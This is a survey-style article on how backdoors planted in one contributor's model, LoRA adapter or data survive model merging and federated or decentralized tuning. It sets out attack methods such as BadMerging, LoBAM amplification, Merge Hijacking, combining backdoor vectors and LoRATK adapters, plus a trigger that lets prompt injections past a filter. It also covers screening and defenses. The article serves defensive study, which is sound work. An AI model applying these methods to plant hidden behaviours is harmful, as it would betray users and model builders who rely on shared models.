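# Poisoning of open-weight models tuned or merged by many contributors

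## How many people come to shape one open-weight model

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone can download and change. The weights are the numbers learned in training, billions of them in a typical model, that turn input text into output text. Anyone with a copy can train it further, combine it with other copies and publish the result, so the model a person runs is often the work of several parties who have never met. A poisoner exploits this by contributing something made to change the shared model in a way its other makers do not want. The contribution can be a batch of training examples, a finished model, a small add-on to a model, or a share of the computation in a joint training run. Researchers study how a behaviour hidden in one contribution reaches the shared model, and whether some way of combining contributions can keep it out.

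Open-weight releases disclose less than open source requires. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data required by the usual definition of open-source AI. Even someone who downloads the original release of such a model, before any outsider has modified it, gets the weights without a full account of what produced them.

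### Models and their descendants

Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals publish models and datasets, is the largest public store of models. *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's ancestry from its weights, reports that the site held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, 441,895 of them tagged for text generation. A large share of these models are altered versions of a few originals. Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by the technology analyst firm Constellation Research, and gained another 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of 2026.

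*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on the site. One tree, which starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1, contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct children. Five were retrained versions, and the rest were quantizations, which are copies stored at lower numerical precision so that they run on cheaper hardware. Only two of the eighteen, both retrained versions, had children of their own, so the other 128 models all descend from those two. Anything hidden in either one would have had many chances to spread to later models.

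The trees have gaps because they rely on uploaders to declare which model they started from. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for checking these declarations, cites a finding that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular made up 49.6% of all downloads. Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, much of it for models that individuals had adapted or compressed and then republished.

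### Fine-tuning and the LoRA adapter

People usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose such as answering medical questions or writing code. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and produces a file as large as the original.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper method, now very common among people who share their work. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original matrix W₀ as it is and learns a change to it in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

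W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and the person training the adapter sets it far below d and k. For example, a 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, B and A each have 4096 × 8 = 32,768 entries, so together they have 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the number in the full matrix. Training starts with B at zero, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the original until the first update.

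LoRA rests on the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough to fit in a low rank. The experiments of Hu and colleagues supported this well, with LoRA matching or beating full fine-tuning on several standard benchmarks. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, they cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only two kinds of matrix. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adapter for Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, takes up about 10 megabytes, while the model takes up 14 gigabytes. Files that small are easy to post and try, and a user can load several at once. A user can also add the product BA permanently to the weights, after which the model runs at its original speed and the adapter no longer exists separately.

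### Task vectors and merging

Once two people have fine-tuned the same base model for different purposes, a third can combine their results without any training. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task vector, which most such methods rely on. A task vector is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's, so it contains every change that fine-tuning made. For a matrix with a LoRA adapter, the task vector is the product BA times the adapter's fixed scaling factor.

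Merging adds several task vectors to the common base:

merged weights = base weights + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Here τᵢ is the i-th task vector and λᵢ is the merging coefficient that scales it. If one weight is 1.00 in the base, 1.20 in a model tuned for code and 0.90 in a model tuned for medicine, the two task vectors have the entries +0.20 and −0.10 for that weight. With both coefficients at 0.3, the merged weight is 1.00 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 1.03. With a single task vector and a coefficient of 1, the formula gives the fine-tuned model. The arithmetic makes sense only if all the models share one architecture and started from the same base.

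Methods differ mainly in how they choose the coefficients. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) lists the common choices: plain task arithmetic often uses 0.3 for every task vector, simple averaging uses one divided by the number of models, and more elaborate methods first remove conflicting entries or fit a separate coefficient for each layer. The person doing the merging chooses the coefficients, usually after the contributors have published their models.

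People merge models because the result can keep most of the accuracy of the specialists it combines. In tests on eight image-recognition tasks, Ilharco and colleagues found that a merge of two models kept on average 98.9% of the two specialists' accuracy, and that the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned a text model called T5 on four language tasks, found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, and added each one's task vector in turn, keeping whichever did best on held-out validation data. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6. The gain is small, but the procedure is instructive because they chose strangers' models solely by their effect on a test score.

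### Four ways for contributions to meet

Merging is one of four ways several parties can shape one model. These ways differ in who acts as the aggregator (the person, server or protocol that combines the contributions) and in how much the aggregator can inspect.

In federated fine-tuning, contributors keep their data private and train in rounds. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A server sends the model and an adapter to every contributor. Each contributor trains the adapter on their own examples and returns it. The server combines the returned adapters into one and sends it out for the next round. The paper's experiments used ten contributors and 100 rounds. Hospitals and banks are the standard examples of parties that might want this, because they hold useful records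 they cannot hand over. Federated fine-tuning is also the closest setting to the one for which researchers designed robust aggregation rules. These rules combine updates in ways that limit the influence of a minority of Byzantine contributors, who may send anything, by fault or by malice.

Decentralized post-training goes further and spreads the training itself over machines whose owners need not trust one another. Designs differ in what the machines exchange, and *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies one in which they exchange ordinary text. The participants use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes a group of answers to each question. A fixed rule scores the answers, for instance by checking the final result of a sum, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each participant writes some of the answers, sends them to all the others,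 then scores the whole collection and updates its own copy of the model. There is no central server, so every participant acts as its own aggregator. Most of the paper's experiments had four participants, and a training step covered 32 questions with twelve answers each.

In the fourth and oldest route, many people supply training examples and one party trains a model on the combined set. The examples may come from paid crowd workers, public collections of conversations with chatbots, or what users type into a service. Zhao and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the cost of inserting poisoned examples into such sources at no more than $100.

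| Route | Who aggregates | What a contributor sends | How often | What the aggregator can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging finished models | A user, often at home | A fine-tuned model or a LoRA adapter | Once | All the weights, and the model's answers to any test question; not the training data |
| Federated fine-tuning | A server | An updated adapter | Every round | Each contributor's update; not the private data behind it |
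| Decentralized post-training (GRPO version) | Each participant for itself | Written answers | Every training step | The text and its score; not how the sender produced it |
| Pooled training data | Whoever trains the model | Training examples | Before training, or in a continuing stream | Every example, though often too many to read and with no reliable author |

These routes combine in real models. A contributor to a federated run may train in good faith on a public dataset that someone else has poisoned, the case Zhao and colleagues examined. Someone may then upload the finished model to Hugging Face, where a fourth or fifth party merges it with another model.

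### Backdoors

Most of the research concerns one kind of poisoning, the backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Liu and colleagues built a fairly harmless one by taking a LoRA adapter that improves Llama-2-7B at programming and training it further to mention Amazon when triggered by a question about OpenAI. None of the clean adapter's answers to such questions contained the word "Amazon", compared with 85% of the poisoned adapter's. That 85% is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the hidden behaviour. It means little without the clean adapter's rate, since an unpoisoned model might also produce the behaviour now and then.

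Poisoning the adapter hardly affected the model's programming ability. On a benchmark of short coding problems, the model scored 0.174 without an adapter, 0.198 with the clean one and 0.194 with the poisoned one. A user who chose the poisoned adapter for coding and tested it on coding would have seen no sign of a problem.

A trigger can be a topic, as here, an odd string of letters that nobody types by accident, or a common word such as "Firstly", which Zhao and colleagues used in some of their experiments. A rare string is useful mainly to an attacker who can get it into the finished model's input, but a common word can harm ordinary users, who will set off the backdoor without knowing it.

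A contribution can also make a model worse without adding a backdoor, through carelessness or on purpose. Early poisoning research dealt largely with deliberate attacks of this kind. Ordinary testing has a fair chance of catching the damage, because it shows on ordinary inputs. Merging honest contributions also lowers accuracy somewhat, as the 91.2% above shows, so a drop in quality is weak evidence of malice.

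Another kind of change removes a model's refusals. Developers train most chat models to decline certain requests, and further fine-tuning can undo that training, sometimes unintentionally. Many people want models without refusals. In late October 2026, the list of trending models on Hugging Face's *Models* page included several labeled in their names as "uncensored" or "abliterated", the community's word for a model stripped of its refusals. One of them had 1.73 million downloads. The change is disclosed in these models' names, and it affects refusals across the board without needing a trigger.

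Malware in a model file is a conventional computer security problem, because some file formats can carry code that runs when the user loads the model. A backdoor needs no such code because it consists of the values of the weights, stored in a correctly formatted file.

The boundary between poisoning and backdoors is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Blagoev and colleagues named their paper after an attack that taught other participants' models to begin their reasoning on arithmetic problems with "All hail to the thief". The behaviour needs no special trigger, so the attack is poisoning but not a backdoor in the strict sense. Their attack success rates measure how often ordinary answers show the planted behaviour, so they are not directly comparable with rates for triggered inputs.

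### The attacker

Studies of these attacks differ in detail but mostly assume the same sort of adversary: one contributor, or a few acting together, who control what they themselves supply and nothing else. They can train their contribution however they like. They know the base model, which is public, and often the general method of aggregation. They cannot alter what others contribute, set the merging coefficients, or run the server. The aggregator is honest. (A dishonest one could put a backdoor straight into the finished model and would have no need of poisoned contributions.)

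Within these limits, assumptions about the attacker vary by route. Zhang and colleagues allow exactly one poisoned model in a merge, from an attacker who may not know which other tasks the merge will include. In Liu and colleagues' work, the attacker uploads an adapter like any other user of an open platform. Blagoev and colleagues usually make one participant in four dishonest, and give that participant the scoring rule and worked solutions to the questions. The weakest attacker, in Zhao and colleagues' federated experiments, only publishes data and takes no part in the training.

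When an attacker depends on others choosing their contribution, it must do its advertised job about as well as an honest one would, because people don't merge bad models. A single attacker's share of the contributions also varies widely, from 1% in a federated run with a hundred participants to a third in a merge of three models.

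## How a backdoor survives when models are averaged

### Why merging ought to dilute a backdoor

Merging multiplies each contributor's weight changes by a coefficient, often around 0.3. This shrinks any backdoor along with the other changes, so a backdoor that works perfectly in the attacker's own model may do nothing after the merge.

Merging can weaken a backdoor until it stops working. Suppose a model scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. On some question, the base model scores the right answer 5 points above the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The attacker's fine-tuning adds 10 points to the wrong answer whenever the trigger is present, so in the attacker's own model the wrong answer leads by 5. Someone then merges this model with others at a coefficient of 0.3. If scores change in proportion to the weights, the fine-tuning now adds only 3 points,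 and the right answer leads by 2. In this example, the backdoor would work only at a coefficient above 0.5.

Useful skills can survive the same shrinkage because they often need a smaller change in the model's scores. Suppose the base model scores the right answer to a medical question 1 point below a wrong one, and an honest contributor's fine-tuning raises the right answer's score by 8 points. Multiplied by 0.3, that gain is 2.4 points, which is still enough to put the right answer ahead.

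Real networks don't respond proportionally to changes in their weights, but the arithmetic is a fair guide to what attackers have tried. They can make the push larger, since a push of 20 points shrinks to 6 after averaging and still exceeds the base model's lead of 5. Or they can pick a trigger that already reduces the base model's lead, so a smaller push is enough.

Before anyone had designed attacks of this kind, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Here's a Free Lunch* averaging a suspect model with others of the same type to remove any backdoor. In their main experiments, they trained copies of BERT, an early, small language model, to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. They planted a different backdoor in each of five copies by altering 20% of the training examples. The triggers included rare words, an inserted sentence and a particular grammatical structure.

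Averaging one backdoored copy with one clean copy cut the attack success rate from 100% to 59% for the rare words, and from 100% to 35% for the inserted sentence. Averaging all five backdoored copies with a clean one, with equal weight, cut the two rates to 13% and 4%. A fully clean model gave the attacker's answer on 9% and 4% of the same inputs through ordinary mistakes, so almost nothing of these two backdoors remained. Accuracy on normal reviews was about 93%, slightly better than that of the backdoored copies. Averaging the five backdoored copies without a clean one worked nearly as well, giving 17% and 4%, because the four models without a given backdoor counteracted it. Arora and colleagues reported an average reduction of about 75% over four datasets.

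These results depend on two favorable conditions. The five backdoors differed from one another, and none of them was built to withstand merging.

Zhang and colleagues found the same fragility in image models. They used each of four established backdoor attacks to poison one model, then merged that model with five clean ones trained for other tasks. BadNets, the simplest attack, teaches a model to link a fixed patch in the picture to a class the attacker chooses. It worked on 100% of images with the patch before the merge and on about 5% or fewer afterwards. The paper's introduction gives a general success rate of less than 20% for older attacks, which is slightly too low for Dynamic Backdoor, the most resistant of the four. That attack adjusts its trigger during training, and its success rate after merging was between 3% and 28%, depending on the merging method and the dataset.

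### A trigger that works at any coefficient

Zhang and colleagues then worked out why the older attacks failed and built a successful one, BadMerging. Their models were versions of CLIP, which has two halves. One half turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and the other turns each class name into a list of the same kind. CLIP classifies the picture by picking the name whose list is closest to the picture's. Contributors fine-tune only the picture half.

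A merge with one dishonest contributor has the weights

merged weights = base weights + honest contributions + λτ

where τ is the attacker's task vector and λ is its coefficient. The researchers followed the features of triggered pictures as λ rose from 0 to 1. At 0, the features depended on what each picture showed. At 1, they formed a tight cluster that the model took for the target class. In between, they moved gradually from one position to the other. Ordinary backdoor training only makes sure of what happens at 1. At the small coefficients people really use, the features have not yet reached the cluster, and the model still sees the picture for what it is.

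BadMerging trains a backdoor to work at every value of λ from 0 to 1. For λ = 0, the attacker designs a small patch that pushes the untouched base model towards the target class. The attacker can't see the honest contributions, but the base model is a good substitute for a merge of them because task vectors for different tasks hardly overlap. Their average cosine similarity was 0.042, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For λ = 1, the attacker uses the same patch in backdoor training. The backdoor can still fail at values in between, because the region of features that counts as the target class has a curved boundary, and a path between two points inside it can pass outside. The attacker therefore also trains on random blends of the features at the two ends until the blends fall inside the region too.

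With one backdoored model among six, BadMerging succeeded on 97% to nearly 100% of triggered images under five merging methods. The merged model's average accuracy on clean images was 76.4%, compared with 76.5% for a merge without the attacker. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, the designed patch without backdoor training succeeded 18% of the time under task arithmetic, the blended training with an ordinary patch 22%, and the two together 98%. Success fell from 100% with two merged models to 93% with eight, so merging more models diluted the backdoor, but too little to protect against it.

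These figures are for what Zhang and colleagues call an on-task attack, in which the backdoor affects the task that the attacker's model was advertised for. Their off-task attack is more worrying because it affects a task from another contributor's model. In one example, the attacker contributes a CIFAR-100 model, and an honest contributor supplies one that reads traffic signs. The merged model then mistakes signs carrying the patch, such as speed limit signs, for stop signs. The attacker needs the name of the target class and a few pictures of it (five in the experiments), but no other knowledge of the honest contributor's data. The stop-sign attack succeeded on 93% to 99% of triggered images. Attacks were somewhat less successful when the target was one of 196 similar models of car. Under task arithmetic, the success rates for the three cars tested ranged from 87% to 96%.

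A user can't find an off-task backdoor by testing the attacker's model on its advertised task, because the backdoor affects a different task that can't be tested until after the merge.

### Amplifying the backdoor

Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could retrain the model's entire image encoder. But most people who share adapted models use LoRA, and Yin, Zhang and colleagues found in *LoBAM* (2024) that BadMerging is much less effective with it. On-task success fell from 99% with full fine-tuning to 57% with a rank-8 adapter, and off-task success fell from 98% to 35%. This is probably because the adapter changes the weights much less. Full fine-tuning moved the malicious model's weights a distance of 129 from the base, while the rank-8 adapter moved them only 5.

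For a moment, then, LoRA looked like an accidental safeguard. The attack that Yin and colleagues designed, also called LoBAM, removes it by amplification. The attacker trains two adapters on the same task, one with the backdoor and one without. The skill is common to both, so subtracting the clean one leaves mostly the backdoor. The attacker enlarges this difference and adds it back to the clean one:

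uploaded model = clean model + s × (backdoored model − clean model)

With s = 1, this is the backdoored model. A larger s strengthens the backdoor and leaves the advertised skill roughly unchanged. The subtraction is essential, since success dropped below 1% when Yin and colleagues instead multiplied all the backdoored model's weights by a factor above 2.

In merges of six models over three sets of tasks, LoBAM raised on-task attack success to between 96% and nearly 100% under three of the four merging methods. The fourth, AdaMerging, fits a separate coefficient for each layer and held success to between 74% and 86%.

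Because LoRA makes small changes to a model, an attacker can amplify them to a degree without making the model look unusual. In these experiments, honest contributors used full fine-tuning, and their models' distance from the base model was about 62. The distance for an attacker's adapter amplified six times was 57, so a user who rejected models unusually far from the base would have kept it. Amplifying the adapter fifteen times raised the distance to 158, which would stand out.

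### Merge Hijacking on language models

BadMerging and LoBAM were tested on image classifiers, which output one label from a fixed list. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on three open-weight models that write text, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, each with seven or eight billion parameters. It covered four merging methods. One was plain task arithmetic. The other three, Model Breadcrumbs, DARE and DELLA, delete part of each task vector before adding it, to try to reduce clashes between tasks.

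The attacker in this study supplies one model out of three and knows the base model, but not which tasks the others cover, how many there are, or how the user will merge them. First, the attacker fine-tunes the base model on a few unrelated tasks, once with poisoned examples and once without, and takes the difference between the two results. Because the difference comes from several tasks, it should contain a backdoor that doesn't depend on any one of them. Second, the attacker deletes entries from the difference at random, small ones more often than large ones. Third, the attacker amplifies the remaining entries and adds them to the base model. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes this altered base on the task the model will be advertised for, so that it performs well when someone tries it.

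The merged models covered three tasks: deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether a sentence answers a question, and whether a tweet contains hate speech. The attacker's model was advertised as performing the first task. The trigger was the letters "MG", and the hidden behavior was to answer "merging".

On Llama-3-8B, the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs in all three tasks after plain task arithmetic, and on 92% to 97% under the other three methods. On the other two language models, it worked on 89% to 100%. The table gives the Llama-3-8B results for plain task arithmetic, with accuracy on normal inputs listed for sentence comparison, question answering and hate speech, in that order.

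| Attack on one of three models | Success before merging | Success after merging | Accuracy of the merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77.8 / 84.6 / 85.8% |
| BadNets | 100% | 0% | 68.2 / 84.0 / 85.8% |
| BadMerging | 0% | 0% | 67.0 / 83.0 / 85.6% |
| LoBAM, amplified 2 times | 100% | 0.4% | 54.6 / 80.0 / 83.0% |
| LoBAM, amplified 3.5 times | 100% | 100% | 50.6 / 71.8 / 60.8% |
| Merge Hijacking | 100% | 100% | 74.4 / 84.6 / 84.8% |

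As expected from the toy case, the BadNets backdoor worked every time before the merge and never after it. BadMerging scored zero after the merge, but its backdoor had already failed in the attacker's own model, because its training method relies on the structure of image models and Yuan and colleagues left out the step that designs the trigger. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well a version of BadMerging adapted to text would survive. LoBAM's near-zero success rate at the lower amplification was specific to Llama-3-8B. On Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B, the same attack still succeeded 72% to 88% of the time.

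Amplification again reduced the merged model's accuracy. In Merge Hijacking, a factor of 2 lowered it by 3.4 points on the advertised task and barely changed it on the others. A factor of 3 lowered it by 9 to 15 points on all three tasks, which an attentive user would notice. Without any amplification, the backdoor failed completely on the advertised task but worked on 100% of triggered inputs in the other two. This difference, which the paper doesn't explain, suggests that dilution alone doesn't determine whether a backdoor survives averaging in language models.

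Adding more honest models did not weaken the attack, whose success rate stayed at 100% as the number of merged tasks rose from two to six. Reducing the attacker's share of the merge did weaken it, but only when that share was very small. In a merge of three models, where an equal share is a third, the attack still worked well at a fifth.

These results may not fully carry over to the models people actually merge, because most of the tests used small classification tasks, with 500 training examples each and answers of a word or two. A model that replies "merging" when asked to compare two sentences is also easy to catch if someone sees the answer. The attack succeeded less often as the planted answer got longer, so the figures are weaker evidence about backdoors that produce something like a page of flawed code.

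In some of the additional experiments, however, the backdoor still worked on most triggered inputs after merging. When the hidden behavior was to give the wrong label, which looks like an ordinary mistake, the attack worked on about 96% of triggered inputs. In a merge with a code-writing model, the backdoor appeared on 97% of triggered school mathematics problems and 93% of triggered programming problems, with no loss of accuracy on the mathematics. The most realistic test merged the attacker's model with two mathematics models that others had published, one of them from NVIDIA. The attack's success rate was lower there, at 81% for sentence comparison and 77% for mathematics, but still far higher than that of BadNets, which merging blocks almost completely.

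Yuan and colleagues also tried three ways to clean up after the merge:

- Having another language model reword every input removed many of the triggers and cut success to about 40%. It also took almost five hours for 3,000 inputs.
- CleanGen compares the words a model is about to write with those of a second, trusted model and replaces suspicious ones. It stopped the fixed answer "merging" completely, but accuracy on hate speech fell from 85% to 57%. Against wrong labels it left a success rate of about 70%.
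- Fine-tuning the merged model on 100 clean examples per task, then deleting a fifth of its weights, had no effect. The backdoor still worked every time.

None of these defenses is applied during merging, when a user could still leave a contribution out. Robust aggregation rules are applied then, but they rely on comparing models, and three models trained for different tasks offer little basis for comparison.

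### The backdoor as a vector

LoBAM and Merge Hijacking both rest on subtracting a clean model from a backdoored one. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, gave this difference a name and studied it directly. Their backdoor vector is

backdoor vector = weights of the backdoored model − weights of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task

The weight change that carries a backdoor behaves much like a task vector for an unwanted task. Adding more of it to a clean CLIP model sharply raised the attack success rate but barely changed accuracy on clean images.

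Pawlak and colleagues then compared backdoor vectors with one another. Those from BadMerging had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs. Task vectors of clean models trained on the same data scored 0.56 and 0.54, so the backdoors resembled each other more than the clean models did. Vectors from BadNets were less alike, at 0.39 and 0.47. The researchers attribute the difference to the trigger. In BadNets, training must create the link between patch and class from scratch, while BadMerging's patch exploits a weakness already present in the base model. Since every attacker starts from the same public base, their BadMerging backdoors are similar.

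Because of this similarity, adding one attack's backdoor vector often strengthened another attack, even when the two patches were in different corners of the picture. Arora and colleagues relied on each backdoor being outnumbered, and so cancelled, by models that lack it. That cancellation is therefore less dependable when several attackers exploit the same weakness in the base model.

A trigger of this kind can work even when nobody has contributed a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues merged only the five honest models, none of them trained on CIFAR-100, and their designed patch still fooled the merged model on 96% of CIFAR-100 images. Pawlak and colleagues saw the same effect in merges of clean models. This is not poisoning, and no way of screening or combining contributions can stop it, because the weakness is in the base model. Honest training on the targeted task seems to help, since the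 18% reported for the patch without backdoor training came from a merge that included a CIFAR-100 model.

Honest training also explains why attacks do worse when all the merged models share one task, as when someone averages several models trained for the same task to get a better result. Pawlak and colleagues merged one BadMerging model with nine clean ones for the same task, using a coefficient of 0.1 for each. The attack succeeded on 27% of triggered images for CIFAR-100 and 84% for ImageNet-100, compared with almost all triggered images in a merge of six models for six different tasks. Zhang and colleagues had reported success rates above 90% for same-task merges as well. The two papers used different target classes, and results in the later paper vary a good deal by class, which may explain part of the gap.

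An attacker can overcome even same-task dilution by merging several backdoors before uploading anything. Pawlak and colleagues added up five backdoor vectors and kept only the entries whose sign was the same in all five. Those entries presumably belong to the backdoor, and the rest to chance differences between training runs. The combined vector raised the attack's success rate in the ten-model merges from 27% to 97% and from 84% to almost 100%. Some of this gain is amplification, because adding five vectors makes the shared entries larger. Choosing the right entries also matters, since keeping the same number of randomly chosen ones gave only 36% on CIFAR-100. The technique also raised the success rate of BadNets in merges of six same-task models from below 1% to 100%, while accuracy fell by less than one point.

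#### Subtracting a backdoor nobody has seen

If backdoor vectors resemble one another, a defender might weaken an unknown one by subtracting a known one, as Pawlak and colleagues propose. The defender plants a harmless backdoor with a plain white square as the trigger, computes its vector, and subtracts a fraction of it during the merge. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, target or data, or whether there is an attacker.

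In the ten-model merges, subtracting with a coefficient of 0.5 lowered the success rate of ordinary BadMerging from 27% to 11% on CIFAR-100 and from 84% to 51% on ImageNet-100. Accuracy fell by about 0.7 points. The defense was much less effective against the combined backdoors. With a coefficient of 0.3, the stronger of two versions lowered their success rate from 97% to 89% on CIFAR-100 and left it at almost 100% on ImageNet-100.

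This defense halves the success of a known attack but barely reduces that of an improved one, so it is not enough to rely on. Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the defense a simple baseline for others to build on. They tested it only on image models, so it is an open question whether backdoor vectors in language models are similar enough for subtraction to work.

### One backdoor adapter, many useful ones

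In all these attacks, the backdoor has to survive a merge done by someone else. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who does the merging before uploading anything. The attacker trains one LoRA adapter that contains only a backdoor, combines it with useful adapters that other people have published, and uploads the results as if they were ordinary adapters for coding, mathematics or medicine.

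The combination needs no training. If a useful adapter changes a weight matrix by B₁A₁ and the backdoor adapter changes it by B₂A₂, the model with both has

W = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

The sum of the two products is also a low-rank change, so the attacker can store it as a single adapter whose rank is at most the sum of the two ranks. For example, two rank-8 adapters combine into one of rank 16 or less, and the file remains small. The attacker also sets the coefficients, so the backdoor is diluted only if the attacker chooses to dilute it.

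Liu, Zhong and colleagues found that the combined adapters kept both the useful skill and the backdoor. The method mainly reduces the attacker's work. Previously, each poisoned adapter needed its own training run and its own data for the advertised task. Now the attacker can train the backdoor once and add it to public adapters that already have useful skills. The paper also points out that users are more willing to try a stranger's adapter than a stranger's whole model.

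The earlier adapter study by Liu and colleagues may help explain why a backdoor and a skill fit together so easily. They planted the "Amazon" backdoor in an adapter for mathematics, where it appeared in 92.5% of answers to questions about OpenAI. They then removed the adapter's changes from one kind of layer at a time. Language models alternate between attention layers, which combine information from different words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word's information separately. The backdoor's success rate fell to 35% without the adapter's feed-forward part, but stayed at 75% or more when they removed any single attention part. A second backdoor, which made the model negative about Joe Biden, also weakened without the feed-forward part.

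Removing the feed-forward part did not lower the mathematics score, which was 0.305, compared with 0.302 for a complete clean adapter. Much of the backdoor thus lay in weights that the skill did not need, which would explain why combining the two does so little damage. This evidence is limited, though, because the clean adapter had raised the score only from 0.277, and a loss is hard to detect when the gain is so small. Deleting the feed-forward part is also not a dependable defense. The backdoor ended up there without anyone directing it, and an attacker who expects the deletion could train the other layers instead.

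*JailbreakLoRA* (2026), a later study of malicious adapters on sharing sites, describes the attack and the useful skills as largely unrelated goals that tend to interfere when one adapter has to learn both. Training the backdoor separately, as in LoRATK, avoids that conflict during training, but the two sets of changes could still interfere once added together.

Merging one of these ready-made adapters with several others at small coefficients shrinks the backdoor, as in the toy case. An attacker who expects this can amplify the backdoor part of the adapter before uploading it, though this may damage the skill that makes people download it. Loading the adapter alone at full strength, the normal way to use one, does not dilute the backdoor.

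## What inspecting a single contribution can and cannot find

A model-sharing site or a careful user could try to keep out poisoned contributions by testing each one before anyone builds on it and admitting only those that pass. This makes the resulting models safe only if the tests find the poisoned contributions and harmless contributions stay harmless when someone combines them.

Sites could start with very basic checks. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon found public adapters made for a different version of the base model than the one declared, and others that barely changed the model. These may well be honest mistakes, but nothing had stopped the files from circulating.

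Good task scores don't show that an adapter is clean, because Liu, Zhong and colleagues were able to add a backdoor to adapters that already worked well. A useful screen has to check for the backdoor itself, either in the adapter's answers or in its weights.

### Probing an adapter's answers

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tried both kinds of screen on the same adapters. The adapters filtered messages to a chatbot by classifying them as harmless or as prompt injections, which are messages written to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. The base model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and the clean training set had 546 examples. Lelle added injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labeled "benign". RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards. Anyone who knew the phrase could then get a malicious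 message past the filter.

The backdoor had no effect with 10 poisoned examples, but with 25, a little over 4% of the training set, it worked on every injection in the test. Between 18 and 22 examples, success depended heavily on the random choices in each run, including which injections Lelle picked to poison. Accuracy on ordinary messages was 95.7% with 25 poisoned examples, the same as with none. Larger models were easier to poison. On the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, 15 examples gave an average success rate of 96%, compared with 31% on the small one.

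A tester who doesn't know the trigger might still find the backdoor, because it also responds to similar phrases. Lelle tried 42 phrases on an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples. Other RFC citations activated the backdoor 96% of the time if they included a section number and 90% of the time if they didn't. Citations of other technical standards in the same form activated it only 17% of the time. The model had learned to react to the term "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general, so a tester needs to guess roughly the right word.

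The word that sets off the backdoor also varies between models. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 learned from the same poisoned examples to react to "per", and almost any phrase that began with that word set off the backdoor, even if it was meaningless. Lelle then tried a different trigger on the small Qwen model, using a longer phrase of mostly common words about an administrator's override. This backdoor was less reliable, at 79%, but none of the other kinds of phrase on the list set it off.

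Lelle's behavioral screen puts 21 phrases in front of known injections and counts how often the adapter calls the result benign. The warning signs are a high average and a single phrase that scores far above the average. Lelle calibrated the screen on four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, each of the latter trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Either sign alone identified all 30 if the list included any RFC citations, even without the exact trigger. Without RFC citations, the two signs identified 25 and 26. The missed adapters all had fewer than 20 poisoned examples, so their backdoors were unreliable anyway.

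The screen raised no false alarms, but only because Lelle set the threshold just above the highest score of the four clean adapters. Four adapters are too few to estimate how often it would flag a clean one. The task also made probing easy, because a filter with two possible answers can go wrong in only one way that helps an attacker. An adapter for general conversation could hide any behavior, so a tester would have to guess the behavior as well as the trigger.

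### Reading the weights

Scanning the weights requires no guesses about the trigger. For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes, Lelle measured the size of the change, then calculated how much these sizes varied within the adapter. On the small Qwen model, they varied more in every poisoned adapter than in any clean one. The scan therefore caught all the poisoned adapters that probing had missed, but the lowest variation in a poisoned adapter was only about 1% above the highest in a clean one.

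The scan did not carry over to other models. On the larger Qwen model, a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Random differences between training runs changed the weights more than the poisoning did. On Llama, this measure was again close to guessing, although other measures separated the six adapters tested. Even on the small Qwen model, the threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. A site could set a separate threshold for each rank, since an adapter's configuration file lists its rank, but it would need known clean and poisoned examples for each.

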